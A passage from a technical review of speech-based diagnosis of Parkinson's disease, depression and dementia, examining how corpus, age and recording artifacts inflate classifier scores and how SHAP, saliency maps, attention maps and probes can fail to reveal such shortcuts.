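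| Giri and colleagues | Spanish, Czech → German | AUC | 0.905 (pooled) | 0.619 |
| Klempíř and Krupička | English → Italian | AUC | up to 0.80 | above 0.90 |

The size of the drop can be misleading when the starting score is low. The EWA classifier lost only 6 points, but its score was already low. Giri and colleagues score individual recordings, and a speaker can contribute several, so their AUCs are not directly comparable with scores calculated per person.

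Results can also depend on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. In *Evaluating the Usefulness of Non-Diagnostic Speech Data for Developing Parkinson's Disease Classifiers*, Zhong, Janse and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on PC-GITA, a Colombian corpus of diagnostic speaking tasks, generalized poorly to a dataset collected for research on turn-taking. Models trained on the turn-taking data did better on PC-GITA. A single external score therefore depends as much on the pair of datasets as on the model.

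The English-to-Italian result is unusual because the model did better on the Italian speakers than on unfamiliar English ones. Klempíř and Krupička trained it on 37 English speakers and tested it on 50 Italian speakers, all of whom read a text aloud. The Italian recordings are probably easier to classify, since the earlier studies that Klempíř and Krupička list all report more than 95% accuracy on them. The Italian patients may be more severely affected, or something else may separate them from the controls. Men make up 19 of the 28 Italian patients and 10 of the 22 controls, but sex alone would give an AUC of only 0.61. The English dataset does not record age or sex, so nobody can check whether the two datasets share a demographic cue.

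*Physiological classification of Parkinson's disease severity using multimodal speech biomarkers* also reports that a model trained on PC-GITA transferred well to Mandarin speakers. On the Mandarin test set, it correctly identified 92.8% to 98.9% of the people in each of five groups, ranging from normal speech to severe impairment. The paper attributes this to the similar, structured speaking tasks and cautions that the results may not extend to everyday speech.

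### When the language itself predicts the diagnosis

Patients are harder to recruit than healthy volunteers, so a team entering a new country may have recordings of healthy speakers only. Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease*. They trained on patients and healthy controls in two languages but only controls in a third, then tested on both groups in the third. Since every training speaker of the third language is healthy, a model can learn to classify anyone who speaks it as healthy.

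Hernandez and colleagues set the decision threshold to reach a sensitivity (the share of patients correctly identified) of at least 0.9 on the training languages. With vectors from HuBERT, a speech foundation model similar to wav2vec 2.0, sensitivity fell to about 0.3 in a new language, while specificity (the share of controls correctly identified) was at least 0.9. Although everyone was recorded repeating "pa-ta-ka", a probe identified the language of patients' recordings with 96% accuracy. Each language came from a different dataset, so the probe may have relied on differences in microphones as much as in language.

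To correct this, they shifted each training language's vectors so that its average healthy speaker matched that of the new language. The probe then performed at about chance. The table gives HuBERT's sensitivity and specificity, with balanced accuracy calculated as their average.

| New language | Before: sensitivity / specificity | Balanced accuracy | After: sensitivity / specificity | Balanced accuracy |
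|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.35 / 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.93 / 0.43 | 0.68 |
| German | 0.28 / 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 0.29 / 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.83 / 0.61 | 0.72 |

With the correction, the model identified many more patients in Czech and German, but it also misclassified almost as many additional controls. The correction clearly improved the separation of patients from controls only in Spanish.

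In *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression that predicts a healthy speaker's vector from the output of a language identification model, then subtracted the prediction from every speaker's vector. Average F1 in the new language rose from 0.52 to 0.87.

That figure needs a baseline. Each test set contained all the patients who spoke the new language but only a fifth of the controls. The corpora have equal numbers of patients and controls, so with P patients there are P/5 controls, and a classifier that calls everyone a patient has an F1 of

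2P / (2P + P/5) = 0.91.

The corrected model's 0.87 is below this. The correction may even have created a shortcut. The regression has 256 inputs and, judging by the corpus sizes, fewer than 200 healthy training speakers for any one task. Kim and colleagues used no regularization in their main result, so if they fitted the regression separately for each task, it could reproduce those speakers' vectors exactly. Subtracting its predictions would then leave a remainder of zero for the healthy training speakers and a nonzero remainder for everyone else, including healthy people in the test set. A classifier could learn that any nonzero remainder means Parkinson's disease. Hamdan and colleagues found a similar leak when they regressed confounders out of speech features.

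### Five depression corpora in one pool

A model trained on pooled corpora may learn to recognize the corpus instead of the illness. Polak and colleagues measured how much this matters using data from 590 speakers in five depression corpora.

| Corpus | Language | Depressed | Not depressed | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS (read passages) | Italian | 58 | 54 | 52% |
| DAIC-WOZ | English | 41 | 100 | 29% |
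| EATD | Mandarin | 30 | 132 | 19% |
| MPDD-Elderly | Mandarin | 11 | 76 | 13% |
| MPDD-Young | Mandarin | 10 | 78 | 11% |
| Total | | 150 | 440 | 25% |

One study represented each speaker with eGeMAPS and with each of five speech foundation models. A probe could identify the speaker's corpus almost perfectly from any of these representations, while always guessing the largest corpus would be right 27.5% of the time. Removing the largest corpus did not make identification harder.

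To find out what this knowledge is worth, suppose a classifier gives everyone the share of depressed speakers in their corpus as a score. The AUC compares each of the 150 depressed speakers with each of the 440 others, which makes 66,000 pairs. The classifier ranks a pair correctly when the depressed speaker comes from the corpus with the higher share. The 58 depressed speakers in ANDROIDS outrank all 386 non-depressed speakers in the other corpora, which gives 22,388 correct pairs. Continuing down the table,

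58 × 386 + 41 × 286 + 30 × 154 + 11 × 78 = 39,592.

Two people from the same corpus tie, and there are

58 × 54 + 41 × 100 + 30 × 132 + 11 × 76 + 10 × 78 = 12,808

such pairs, each worth half a point. Doubling everything to avoid the halves gives

AUC = (2 × 39,592 + 12,808) / (2 × 150 × 440) = 0.697.

Polak and colleagues call this the corpus-only AUC. A real model can exceed it by combining the corpus with signs of depression, and they warn against subtracting the corpus-only AUC from a model's score.

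They then compared pooled cross-validation, in which every corpus contributes speakers to both training and test data, with leave-one-corpus-out testing, in which the model trains on four corpora and is scored on the fifth. The corpus-only score is the same for everyone in the fifth corpus, so it cannot help distinguish them.

| Representation | Pooled AUC | AUC with the corpus left out |
|---|---|---|
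| eGeMAPS | 0.629 | 0.475 |
| HuBERT | 0.665 | 0.456 |
| WavLM-Base | 0.675 | 0.467 |
| WavLM-Base+ | 0.680 | 0.472 |
| mHuBERT-147 | 0.681 | 0.461 |
| XLS-R | 0.725 | 0.434 |

No representation did better than guessing on a new corpus. XLS-R ranked best in the pooled test but worst on a new corpus, and eGeMAPS went from worst to best.

The gap between the columns could have many causes, so Polak and colleagues isolated the effect of the unequal shares by shuffling the depression labels within each corpus. This removes any link between speech and depression but preserves each corpus's share of depression labels, which ranges from 11% to 52%. With the three Mandarin corpora, the corpus-only AUC was 0.567 and pooled testing had an advantage of 0.003. Adding DAIC-WOZ raised the corpus-only AUC to 0.621 and the advantage to 0.023, and using all five corpora raised them to 0.697 and 0.060. The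 advantage increased with the corpus-only AUC, as predicted, but three overlapping sets of corpora are not enough to establish the shape of the relationship.

They also removed speakers until every corpus had 19% depressed speakers. This lowered the corpus-only AUC to 0.501. The gap between pooled and left-out testing fell from 0.206 to 0.023 for WavLM-Base and from 0.113 to −0.032 for eGeMAPS, and neither remaining gap differs clearly from zero. Removing a similar number of speakers without changing each corpus's share of depressed speakers hardly affected the gap.

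The two experiments give different estimates of the effect. In the shuffling experiment, unequal shares account for 0.060 of the gap, while equalizing them removes 0.183 for WavLM-Base. Shuffled labels are mostly noise, which may stop a classifier from learning the shares well, so 0.060 could be too low. Equalizing may exaggerate the effect, because it leaves about 86 depressed speakers, compared with about 116 in the comparison sample of the same total size. Unequal shares clearly contribute to the pooled score, but by an uncertain amount.

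Reweighting the training data would let researchers keep all their speakers, but it was not a reliable fix. It halved the gap for eGeMAPS, but for WavLM-Base the gap fell only from 0.206 to 0.194.

### Why a drop does not identify its cause

Unequal shares cannot explain every drop. Giri and colleagues pooled Parkinson's data that are nearly balanced in each language, and the same formula gives a corpus-only AUC of 0.52 for their recordings. The model's AUC still fell from 0.905 to 0.619 when they left out German.

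Either a shortcut that works in only one corpus or a difference in the patients would produce such a fall. The Spanish patients average 37.6 on a standard scale of motor symptoms and the German patients 22.7, though on slightly different versions of the scale. Milder illness is harder to hear, so even a model that relied entirely on real signs of Parkinson's disease should do worse on the German speakers.

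Labels can also differ between corpora. In those that Polak and colleagues used, "depressed" means a clinician's diagnosis in ANDROIDS and a score above a questionnaire cut-off in the others. A model that had learned one definition perfectly would still make errors under another. Differences in file processing further confound comparisons between corpora, as with the older Bridge2AI spectrograms.

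Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, trained a classifier on transcripts from three corpora and tested it on a fourth, repeating this for each corpus. The AUC ranged from 0.520 on NCMMSC to 0.968 on Chou, both Mandarin corpora. Microphone differences are unlikely to explain this gap because transcripts contain no hiss or echo, although poor sound can cause transcription errors. The speaking task is a more likely explanation, because NCMMSC mixes picture descriptions with word fluency tests and free conversation. Lu and colleagues also combined Alzheimer's disease with milder cognitive impairment under the label "at risk", so the label covers different illnesses in different corpora.

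They looked for an explanation in 70 measurable features of speech and language, and found that 59 differed between patients and controls in opposite directions in at least two of the four corpora. Chance alone could produce a similar number. A feature unrelated to the illness would be equally likely to be higher or lower in patients in each corpus, so the chance that its four directions wouldn't all match is 1 − 2/16 = 87.5%. About 61 of 70 such features would therefore show a conflict. The count shows that few of these features are dependable across corpora, but it can't establish that recording protocols reversed real signs of dementia. The share of silence in a recording, a commonly used sign of dementia, was lower in patients than in controls in NCMMSC but higher in patients in the other three corpora.

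A team that chooses its training data by external score alone can end up with the data that has the worse artifact. Sun and colleagues got better results on an independent corpus when they trained on the raw Pitt recordings, whose silent parts reveal the diagnosis, than when they trained on the denoised versions. Denoising may have damaged real signs of dementia, or made the training recordings less like the unprocessed ones in the test corpus.

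A complete failure on new data is also ambiguous. Sha and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on Bridge2AI to detect depression, anxiety and loneliness. In their best result for depression, sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.08, where guessing gives 1. They see no reliable evidence of a signal. But Bridge2AI recruited its participants through specialty clinics, and other illnesses that affect the voice could hide the effects of depression.

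To identify the cause of a drop in performance, researchers have to change one thing at a time. Kopar and colleagues could attribute a large drop to recording conditions because they had two sets of Spanish speakers doing the same tasks. Matched data like these are scarce, and most external tests change the patients, equipment, language and labels at once.

### Shortcuts that the new data share

A high external score is stronger evidence than a high internal one, but it does not rule out a shortcut, because the new data may contain the same one. Age is the obvious risk, because controls in studies of Parkinson's disease and dementia easily end up younger than the patients. Two hospitals can therefore have the same imbalance without sharing any staff or equipment.

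Suppose a model detects only age, and that ages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 years among both patients and controls. Its AUC then depends on the difference between their average ages:

AUC = Φ(difference / (√2 × 10)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If patients in the training hospital are 15 years older than controls, the AUC is 0.86. If the difference at a second hospital is 10 years, the AUC there is 0.76. A developer might well accept that as the normal cost of moving to a new site. In a clinic where people with and without the disease are equally old, the AUC is 0.50.

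Similarly, the UK COVID-19 study was still recruiting people in much the same way when Coppock and colleagues tested their audio model on later participants. The model did as well on them as before, but worse on a matched subset.

In a less certain example, Kopar and colleagues applied their Parkinson's models to TREND, a separate group of older Germans that includes people with dementia. The best model trained on German speakers gave higher Parkinson's scores to dementia patients than to their controls, and could not distinguish dementia from Parkinson's. Kopar and colleagues conclude that it detects a general departure from healthy speech. Age could also have contributed, because the patients were older than the controls in both datasets, by 3.3 years in the German training data and by 3.2 years for the dementia patients in TREND. By the same kind of calculation, age alone would separate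 the dementia patients from their controls with an AUC of about 0.63.

The evidence that these models transfer to TREND at all is weak. Kopar and colleagues tested 540 combinations of model, task and training corpus, and only nine separated the Parkinson's patients from their controls with both an AUC and a balanced accuracy above 0.6. With 18 patients and 18 controls, chance alone would produce an AUC above 0.6 in roughly one comparison in seven.

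Corpora can also resemble each other in ways that make an external test too easy. In the study by Lu and colleagues, a wav2vec 2.0 classifier scored 0.955 on the Chou corpus and 0.835 on TAUKADIAL, but only 0.502 on Pitt and 0.462 on NCMMSC. Yet Chou's patients have mild cognitive impairment, which should be harder to detect than the Alzheimer's disease in Pitt. Chou and TAUKADIAL both average exactly three recordings per speaker, which suggests a similar protocol. If they also shared a clinic or some speakers, leaving one out would not make it new to a model trained on the other.

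Researchers can test for a shared demographic shortcut by fitting the no-audio baseline on age and sex at the first hospital, then scoring both it and the voice model at the second. If the baseline does as well there as the voice model, the external result is no better evidence of disease detection than the internal one. A site where the confounder is absent or reversed, such as one where the controls are older than the patients, provides a more demanding test. A model that relied on age would score at or below 0.5 there.

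## Explaining predictions by input features and attention

Feature attribution methods assign each input feature, or each region of a spectrogram, a share of a model's prediction. When a model's score falls at a new hospital, developers can use these methods to look for the cue that stopped working, which the score alone does not identify. If a Parkinson's model turns out to depend on loudness, they can investigate why the patients' recordings were louder or quieter than the controls'.

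### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to split a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output. *Explainable machine learning for early detection of Parkinson’s disease in aging populations* gives the rule that the SHAP values must satisfy:

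output for this person = average output + sum of the SHAP values.

Suppose a model uses only loudness and jitter, its average output is 0.40, and it gives one patient 0.90. SHAP estimates what the model would predict from the patient's loudness alone by filling in jitter values from other people and averaging the resulting outputs. Suppose this gives 0.70, and the same procedure for jitter alone gives 0.50.

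How much a feature adds depends on the order in which the features become known. If loudness comes first, it adds 0.30 and jitter adds 0.20. If jitter comes first, it adds 0.10 and loudness adds 0.40. SHAP averages over the orders, so loudness gets (0.30 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.35 and jitter gets (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. The total is 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.90, as required. To rank features for a whole dataset, researchers usually average each feature's absolute SHAP values over everyone in it.

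The value of 0.35 describes the model's arithmetic. It would be the same whether the recording was loud because of the patient's illness or because the microphone was closer.

A ranking can also hide a shortcut that several features share. Suppose the developers add a second loudness measure, and either measure alone gives the model all the loudness information it can use. The two loudness measures and jitter can now be added in six possible orders, and averaging over them gives each feature 0.17. Loudness as a whole still accounts for most of the difference from the average, but neither loudness measure ranks above jitter. This can easily happen with eGeMAPS, which contains several measures of loudness.

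### Saliency and attention maps

A network that takes spectrograms as input has no named features to rank. Researchers can instead compute a saliency map, which *Beyond saliency (2025)* describes as a grid of relevance values over time and frequency. Many methods calculate relevance from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the energy at one point of the spectrogram changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a common variant, uses gradients at an internal layer of a convolutional network and produces a coarser heat map.

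A transformer cuts the spectrogram into patches, and each of its layers combines information from the patches using a set of weights. An attention map displays these weights. A large weight means that a patch contributed a lot at that layer, but later layers may discard what it contributed.

A doctor can check a highlighted tumor on an x-ray by looking at it, but a highlighted patch of a spectrogram is harder to check because sounds add together. The same patch can contain the voice, background hiss and an echo, all altered by the microphone, and the highlighting does not separate them. The systematic review *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) adds that regions of a spectrogram are difficult to connect to something a listener would notice, such as a tremor on one syllable. Some cues are also not confined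 to one patch. For example, a microphone that dulls high frequencies affects the upper part of the spectrogram from beginning to end.

Different methods can also produce different maps for the same model, as *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI (2026)* notes in a study of machine sounds. *Listening with Attention (2026)*, a paper on speech recognition, warns that SHAP and gradient methods can highlight inputs that merely correlate with the output, and that small input changes can alter the explanation.

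### Loud patients with paralyzed vocal folds

*Identifying bias in models that detect vocal fold paralysis* (Low, Rao and colleagues, 2024) used SHAP to look for bias in such models. The study compared 77 patients with unilateral vocal fold paralysis, in which one of the two vocal folds does not move, with 77 controls matched for age and sex. Doctors had confirmed the patients' diagnoses by endoscopy. Everyone read a passage aloud and held the vowel "a". The best model had an AUC of 0.87, while clinicians who listened to the recordings scored between 0.74 and 0.81.

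The SHAP analysis identified measures of intensity as important to the predictions. Many of the patients' recordings were more intense than the controls', even though a paralyzed vocal fold tends to weaken the voice. A ranking by the average size of SHAP values would not reveal this mismatch, because it ignores direction, so the model's use of intensity could seem reassuring. To recognize the problem, the researchers had to compare the groups' intensity and know how the condition affects the voice. The clinicians' ratings provided further evidence that patients were over-projecting their voices and that their recordings had a higher amplitude.

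Processing the files for storage had also left the recordings with different lengths, and a direct check on duration showed that length alone could separate patients from controls. SHAP can rank only the features a model receives, and total length is not one of the 88 eGeMAPS features. The set does include the average length of voiced stretches, which for a held vowel is close to the length of the recording. But a developer who saw that feature ranked at the top could easily take it for a sign of poor breath control.

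SHAP therefore helped find the intensity bias, but it did not identify the bias on its own, and the duration bias needed a separate test. When Low and colleagues matched the recordings for length and removed the intensity features, new models performed about as well as the original ones. The voices probably do contain real signs of paralysis, but the new models may also have used other traces of the same bias, such as a different balance between voice and background noise.

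### Loudness in TORGO

Jouaiti and Ma applied SHAP to their dysarthria classifier for TORGO, which used the eGeMAPS features, and found that measures of loudness were the most important. They considered this a plausible shortcut, because loudness depends on microphone placement, recording gain and the speaker's distance from the microphone. But they also describe inappropriate volume as a symptom of dysarthria, so the ranking is equally consistent with a model that learned to recognize dysarthria itself.

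They then scaled the recordings to the same average energy and trained again. The F1 on full recordings rose from 0.82 to 0.83. The leading features were now the variability of the first formant (a resonance of the vocal tract that changes with mouth shape) and of the third MFCC. These look more like signs of impaired articulation than loudness does.

But the classifier trained on silence still scored 0.92 after normalization, so the problem remained. Scaling a whole recording does not change the ratio of speech to background noise, and Schu and colleagues had found that this ratio differs between patients and controls in TORGO. The variability of an MFCC could therefore reflect this difference in ratio as well as articulation.

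The nearly unchanged F1 also makes the first ranking harder to interpret. Loudness was the most important input to the first model, but a second model did about as well without differences in overall volume to rely on. TORGO contains several cues that can replace one another, and a ranking describes only the combination that one model learned.

The rankings also varied depending on whether the training data was full recordings, first seconds or silence. Jouaiti and Ma take this as support for the view that different confounders drive the predictions. But some variation is inevitable, because a formant measured in silence has little to do with the speaker's vocal tract. The rankings could also change with a different split, since the test set has only about three people.

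### Attention in the Bridge2AI model

The Bridge2AI audit is a useful test of attention maps because the data contain a known problem. Age alone predicted Parkinson's disease as well as the voice model did. Using held vowels from 105 patients and 147 controls, Shukla and colleagues examined all 12 layers of one of their five trained models, looking at the attention weights of the transformer position that summarizes the whole recording.

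The attention patterns of patients and controls did not differ significantly, either overall (P = .16) or within the restricted age range (P = .88). The attention maps therefore showed no sign of Parkinson's disease or age, although the model's scores separated the groups fairly well.

This result does not rule out that the model uses age. Attention shows which regions of a spectrogram a network uses, but not the values it finds there. If the model estimated age from pitch, it could put the same weight on the low frequencies of a 45-year-old's voice and a 72-year-old's, but find different values in them.

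An exploratory analysis found more attention below about 600 Hz in patients, with a difference of 0.57 standard deviations. Shukla and colleagues report that the difference was not significant after correction for testing six frequency bands. That is odd, because a difference of this size between groups of 105 and 147 people would give t ≈ 4.5 in an ordinary t-test, which easily passes such a correction. They may have used a different test or fewer independent measurements. Even a significant result would be ambiguous, because this band contains both electrical hum and the fundamental frequency of the voice, which changes with age.

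Another experiment suggests that there may have been no small region for a map to highlight. During training, Shukla and colleagues hid random strips of time and frequency to stop the model from depending on fine details. The AUC was almost the same without this step (0.846) as with it (0.843). They suggest that the model may rely on broad properties of the spectrum, which could include cues to age or recording site. The cue can't have been very simple, though, because a logistic regression on summary statistics of the spectrograms scored only 0.585.

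### Whether the highlighted parts matter to the model

An explanation is faithful if it identifies the inputs the model used. Researchers can test this by removing the parts of a recording that the explanation highlights, or by keeping only those parts, and measuring how the output changes.

Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) compared six attribution methods on a classifier built on HuBERT in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech*. They used PC-GITA recordings of 50 patients and 50 controls, made in a soundproof booth. The classifier was 81.3% accurate. HuBERT takes a raw waveform, so to calculate the relevance of each point in a spectrogram, they converted each recording to a spectrogram and back to a waveform before giving it to the model.

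The methods did well when the researchers kept only the highlighted parts. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, the classifier became more confident for 79% of samples. The lowest figure for any method was 65%. The results were much weaker when the researchers removed the highlighted parts, which changed the output by only 0.001 to 0.013 on average. Mancini and colleagues attribute these small values to the classifier's generally uncertain output. Another possible explanation is that the cue is spread through the whole recording, so either the highlighted parts or the rest would be enough for a diagnosis.

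They also trained a second network to detect Parkinson's disease from the saliency maps alone. Its accuracy was between 78% and 89% depending on the method, compared with 82% for a network trained on the original spectrograms. They interpret this as evidence that the maps contain useful information about the disease. But each map depends on the first classifier's calculations, so the second network may partly be recovering the first one's prediction. Each second network was also trained and tested on recordings from only about ten people in total. The researchers balanced the training and test sets by diagnosis but do not report keeping each speaker's recordings in only one set, so the networks could have scored higher by recognizing individual voices.

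The regions highlighted in the maps were mostly at high frequencies, perhaps corresponding to particular speech sounds. The researchers conclude that the explanations agree with the classifier but are "not easily interpretable by humans". A map can therefore pass a faithfulness test without helping a clinician distinguish a consonant from background hiss. The experiment also does not show whether the methods would find a shortcut, because these recordings had no known shortcut.

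Words are easier to read than spectrograms, but explanations based on words can also mislead. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) studied a language model that detects dementia from transcripts by filling in the blank after "Patient has diagnosis". The model was 83% accurate on 48 people. Integrated gradients mostly highlighted vocabulary from the picture being described, discourse markers and traces of the transcription process. A developer might conclude from this that the model had learned a transcription shortcut.

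The researchers then hid the highest-ranked words to measure how far the predicted probability of dementia fell, and restored them to see whether it recovered. The effects were weak, and some went in the wrong direction. The list is therefore poor evidence that the model depended on those words, though redundancy could again hide a real effect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found a similar risk of false alarms with medical images.

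### Rankings from models that perform at chance

SHAP ranks the input features of any model, including one that has learned nothing useful. He, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this problem in *Disentangling Acoustic Cues in Alzheimer's Pathology and Perception*. They selected 30 Mandarin and 30 Greek picture descriptions, half of each from people with Alzheimer's disease. They then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on 21 acoustic features, both for everyone together and for each language and sex separately.

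They also asked 16 Chinese students to judge which speakers had Alzheimer's disease, and trained models to predict those judgments. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the features that mattered for the diagnosis and those that mattered for the students' judgments.

| Speakers | AUC for diagnosis | Better than chance? | Leading features for diagnosis | Agreement with listeners |
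|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | yes | pauses, first formant, jitter | 0.55 |
| Mandarin | 0.83 | yes | length and rate of pauses | 0.54 |
| Greek | 0.60 | no | variability of pitch | 0.10 |
| Women | 0.79 | yes | pauses | 0.52 |
| Men | 0.52 | no | shimmer | 0.06 |

The Greek model did not do significantly better than chance, so there is no reliable Greek result to explain. Without the AUC column, a reader could easily mistake the table for a set of clinical findings. They might conclude, for instance, that Alzheimer's disease shows in intonation more in Greek speakers than in Mandarin speakers, because Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words and leaves it less free to vary. He and colleagues also report that patients and controls in the Greek sample differed significantly in age (P = .017). The model did not receive anyone's age, but it could have inferred age from pitch.

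He and colleagues present their method as an audit that reveals when a model has become unreliable for a group of people. A permutation test of each group's AUC exposed the failures, and that test needs no explanation method. SHAP described what each model relied on, but this description has little value for the Greek and male models.

The Mandarin ranking also needs careful interpretation, even though that model worked. Pause measures rank highest, which seems plausible because longer or more frequent pauses are a recognized sign of dementia. But the recordings come from NCMMSC, the corpus in which Lu and colleagues found less silence in patients than in controls, the opposite of the usual pattern. Their analysis included other speaking tasks, so the same may not hold for these 30 picture descriptions. The recordings also include the health professional's speech, so the pause measures may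 partly reflect how that person conducted the session. The importance ranking alone cannot show whether either problem affects this model.

### From a feature to its cause

The same ambiguity appears in studies that treat a SHAP ranking as a list of disease signs. In *Pilot Study Employing a Machine Learning Approach*, the leading features for Parkinson's disease were the averages of the eleventh and tenth MFCCs, followed by mean pitch. The study chose 20 features by their SHAP values and describes them as reflecting the disease's effects on speech. But mean pitch also differs between men and women and changes with age, and a high-numbered MFCC has no simple meaning to a listener. Selecting features by SHAP does not guard against shortcuts, because a strong shortcut predicts the labels well in the dataset that contains it and therefore tends to rank high and be selected.

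Knowing which feature a model relies on narrows down what the model may be detecting. In the comparison that Ng and colleagues describe, pitch measurements agreed fairly well between microphones, so a model that relies on average pitch is more likely to be detecting age or sex than the microphone. Loudness and the harmonics-to-noise ratio are less informative because disease and equipment both affect them.

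*Acoustic Features of Sustained Phonation for Schizophrenia Classification* compares each feature across the seven locations where the controls made their recordings. The two leading features were the harmonics-to-noise ratio and the skewness of the amplitude, a measure of asymmetry in the waveform. For both, the patients' average fell outside the range of the controls' averages at the seven locations. Removing three features that varied more between locations and differed less between patients and controls reduced performance only slightly.

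These checks are more informative than the ranking alone because they show that differences among the controls' recording locations were too small to explain the gap. But all the patients were recorded in a different room from the controls, and the study acknowledges that this room's acoustics could still have influenced the result. Recording a few healthy volunteers there would provide better evidence about the harmonics-to-noise ratio than ranking it with another method.

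For loudness, researchers could place a second microphone at a fixed distance from everyone's mouth, or use a calibration tone to correct for gain. For pitch, they could compare patients and controls of the same age and sex. The explanation helps researchers choose which variable to investigate, but they need new or better-controlled data to determine the cause.

### How rarely researchers check their explanations

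Ebraheem and colleagues reviewed 30 studies, published up to February 2025, that tried to explain deep learning models for clinical voice or speech. Seven used gradient-based saliency maps, four used SHAP and two used attention. Others removed parts of the model or its input, or plotted the model's internal vectors in two dimensions.

Only six studies checked their explanations using external data, and one compared highlighted moments with human annotations. Ten checked only whether the explanations seemed to fit the existing literature, and twelve reported them without either check. None formally asked clinicians or other intended users to evaluate them.

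Comparing an explanation with the literature is a weak test because researchers can find a reason for almost any result in clinical speech research. They have linked a model's emphasis on high frequencies to muffled speech in Parkinson's disease, and an emphasis on low frequencies to articulation errors and blunted emotion in schizophrenia. Either interpretation may be right, but microphones and file compression also change the balance between high and low frequencies. Ebraheem and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, in which researchers accept explanations that match their expectations and overlook others.

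Agreement between studies can also mislead if they share a dataset. The review notes that the dysarthria experiments all used UA-Speech, where Schu and colleagues could identify every patient from audio without speech. In one of these experiments, Gupta and colleagues found that the saliency maps concentrated on vowels for mildly affected speakers and were diffuse for severely affected ones. The review describes the diffuse pattern as consistent with an unstable voice. Noisier recordings could also produce it, and repeating the analysis on UA-Speech would not show which explanation is correct.

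The underlying models were often questionable. Of the 25 studies whose evaluations the reviewers could assess for bias, 23 were at high risk, mostly because their test sets were small or unrepresentative, and six had leaked test data into training. A faithful explanation of a model trained on leaked data would describe whatever the model had learned from the leak.

Most of these methods also explain predictions only in terms of the input. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification (2026)* observes that this is usual for audio explanations, which do not describe what a network's hidden units encode. For a classifier built on wav2vec 2.0, a saliency map can mark the two seconds of audio that affected the score most, but the network may have extracted the speaker's age, the room's echo and a slurred consonant from that audio.

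## Looking inside the model with probes and sparse autoencoders

To find out what a network extracted from audio, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers each layer calculates and passes to the next. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. In an internal feature audit, researchers therefore either test whether they can predict something specific from the activations, such as the speaker's age, or split the activations into simpler parts and try to identify what each part represents.

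### Reading an attribute with a probe

To train a probe, an investigator freezes the model, runs recordings through it and saves one layer's activations with a label for each recording, such as the speaker's sex. The most common kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a prediction of the label. Investigators keep the probe simple because a large network could work out a speaker's sex from almost any representation of the voice, so its success would be weak evidence about the layer.

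Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, probed three speech recognizers built on Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They averaged each layer's activations over the whole recording, which left 1,024 numbers per layer, and trained separate probes for sex, accent and age. The best probes had F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.94 for sex (random guessing gives 0.50), 0.54 to 0.70 for five accents (guessing gives 0.19) and 0.35 to 0.40 for five age bands (guessing gives 0.20). The most informative layer varied. In Whisper, it was layer 9 of 24 for sex and layer 17 for accent. In a diagnostic model, the layer that feeds the diagnosis matters most, even if an attribute is easier to read from another layer.

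A low score, like the one for age, is harder to interpret than a high one, because averaging over time discards information about timing and a linear probe can't find an attribute that the activations encode nonlinearly. Comparing the score with the best and worst possible scores makes it easier to interpret. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, probed chest x-ray models for the patient's age and got an average error of 11.3 to 11.9 years. Guessing the average age every time would give an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to estimate age from the same x-rays had an error of 6.4 years. The diagnostic models therefore encoded some information about age, but much less than the images contain.

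Researchers also use probes to look for the disease itself. In *Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment*, Yue, Kayande and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on each layer of Whisper-Medium to find where it represents dysarthria and its severity. A probe trained on clinical labels can use a shortcut, just as a diagnostic model can. If the dysarthric speakers' recordings are noisier, the probe may classify speakers accurately by detecting the noise instead of the dysarthria.

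It is easy to mistake what a model encodes for what it uses. In *What Does a Pathological Speech Assessment Model Know about Acoustic Features?*, Nguyen, Fredouille and colleagues (2026) studied a wav2vec 2.0 model that rates how intelligible people are after treatment for cancer of the mouth or throat. They had recordings of 87 patients and 40 controls. They calculated how strongly each layer's activations correlate with 25 acoustic measures from eGeMAPS, rather than training probes. In the last layer, the correlation averaged 0.77 for spectral measures, 0.71 for pitch and loudness, and 0.65 for voice quality. They conclude that the model relies more on spectral measures, pitch and loudness than on voice quality, and consider this medically plausible because none of the patients had cancer of the larynx.

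The correlations do not show what the model relies on, because Nguyen and colleagues never changed the activations to see whether the rating changed. They also give no correlations for the network before it was trained on patients' speech, so the ranking might have been the same without that training. The measure with the highest correlation, the first MFCC, mostly reflects the balance between low and high frequencies, which also depends on the microphone.

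### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only what the investigator thought to look for and has labels for. Nobody can probe the Bridge2AI model for recruitment site, for instance, because the dataset does not identify sites. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. The method assumes that a network can represent more features than it has activations by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern spread over many activations. The SAE learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of those directions.

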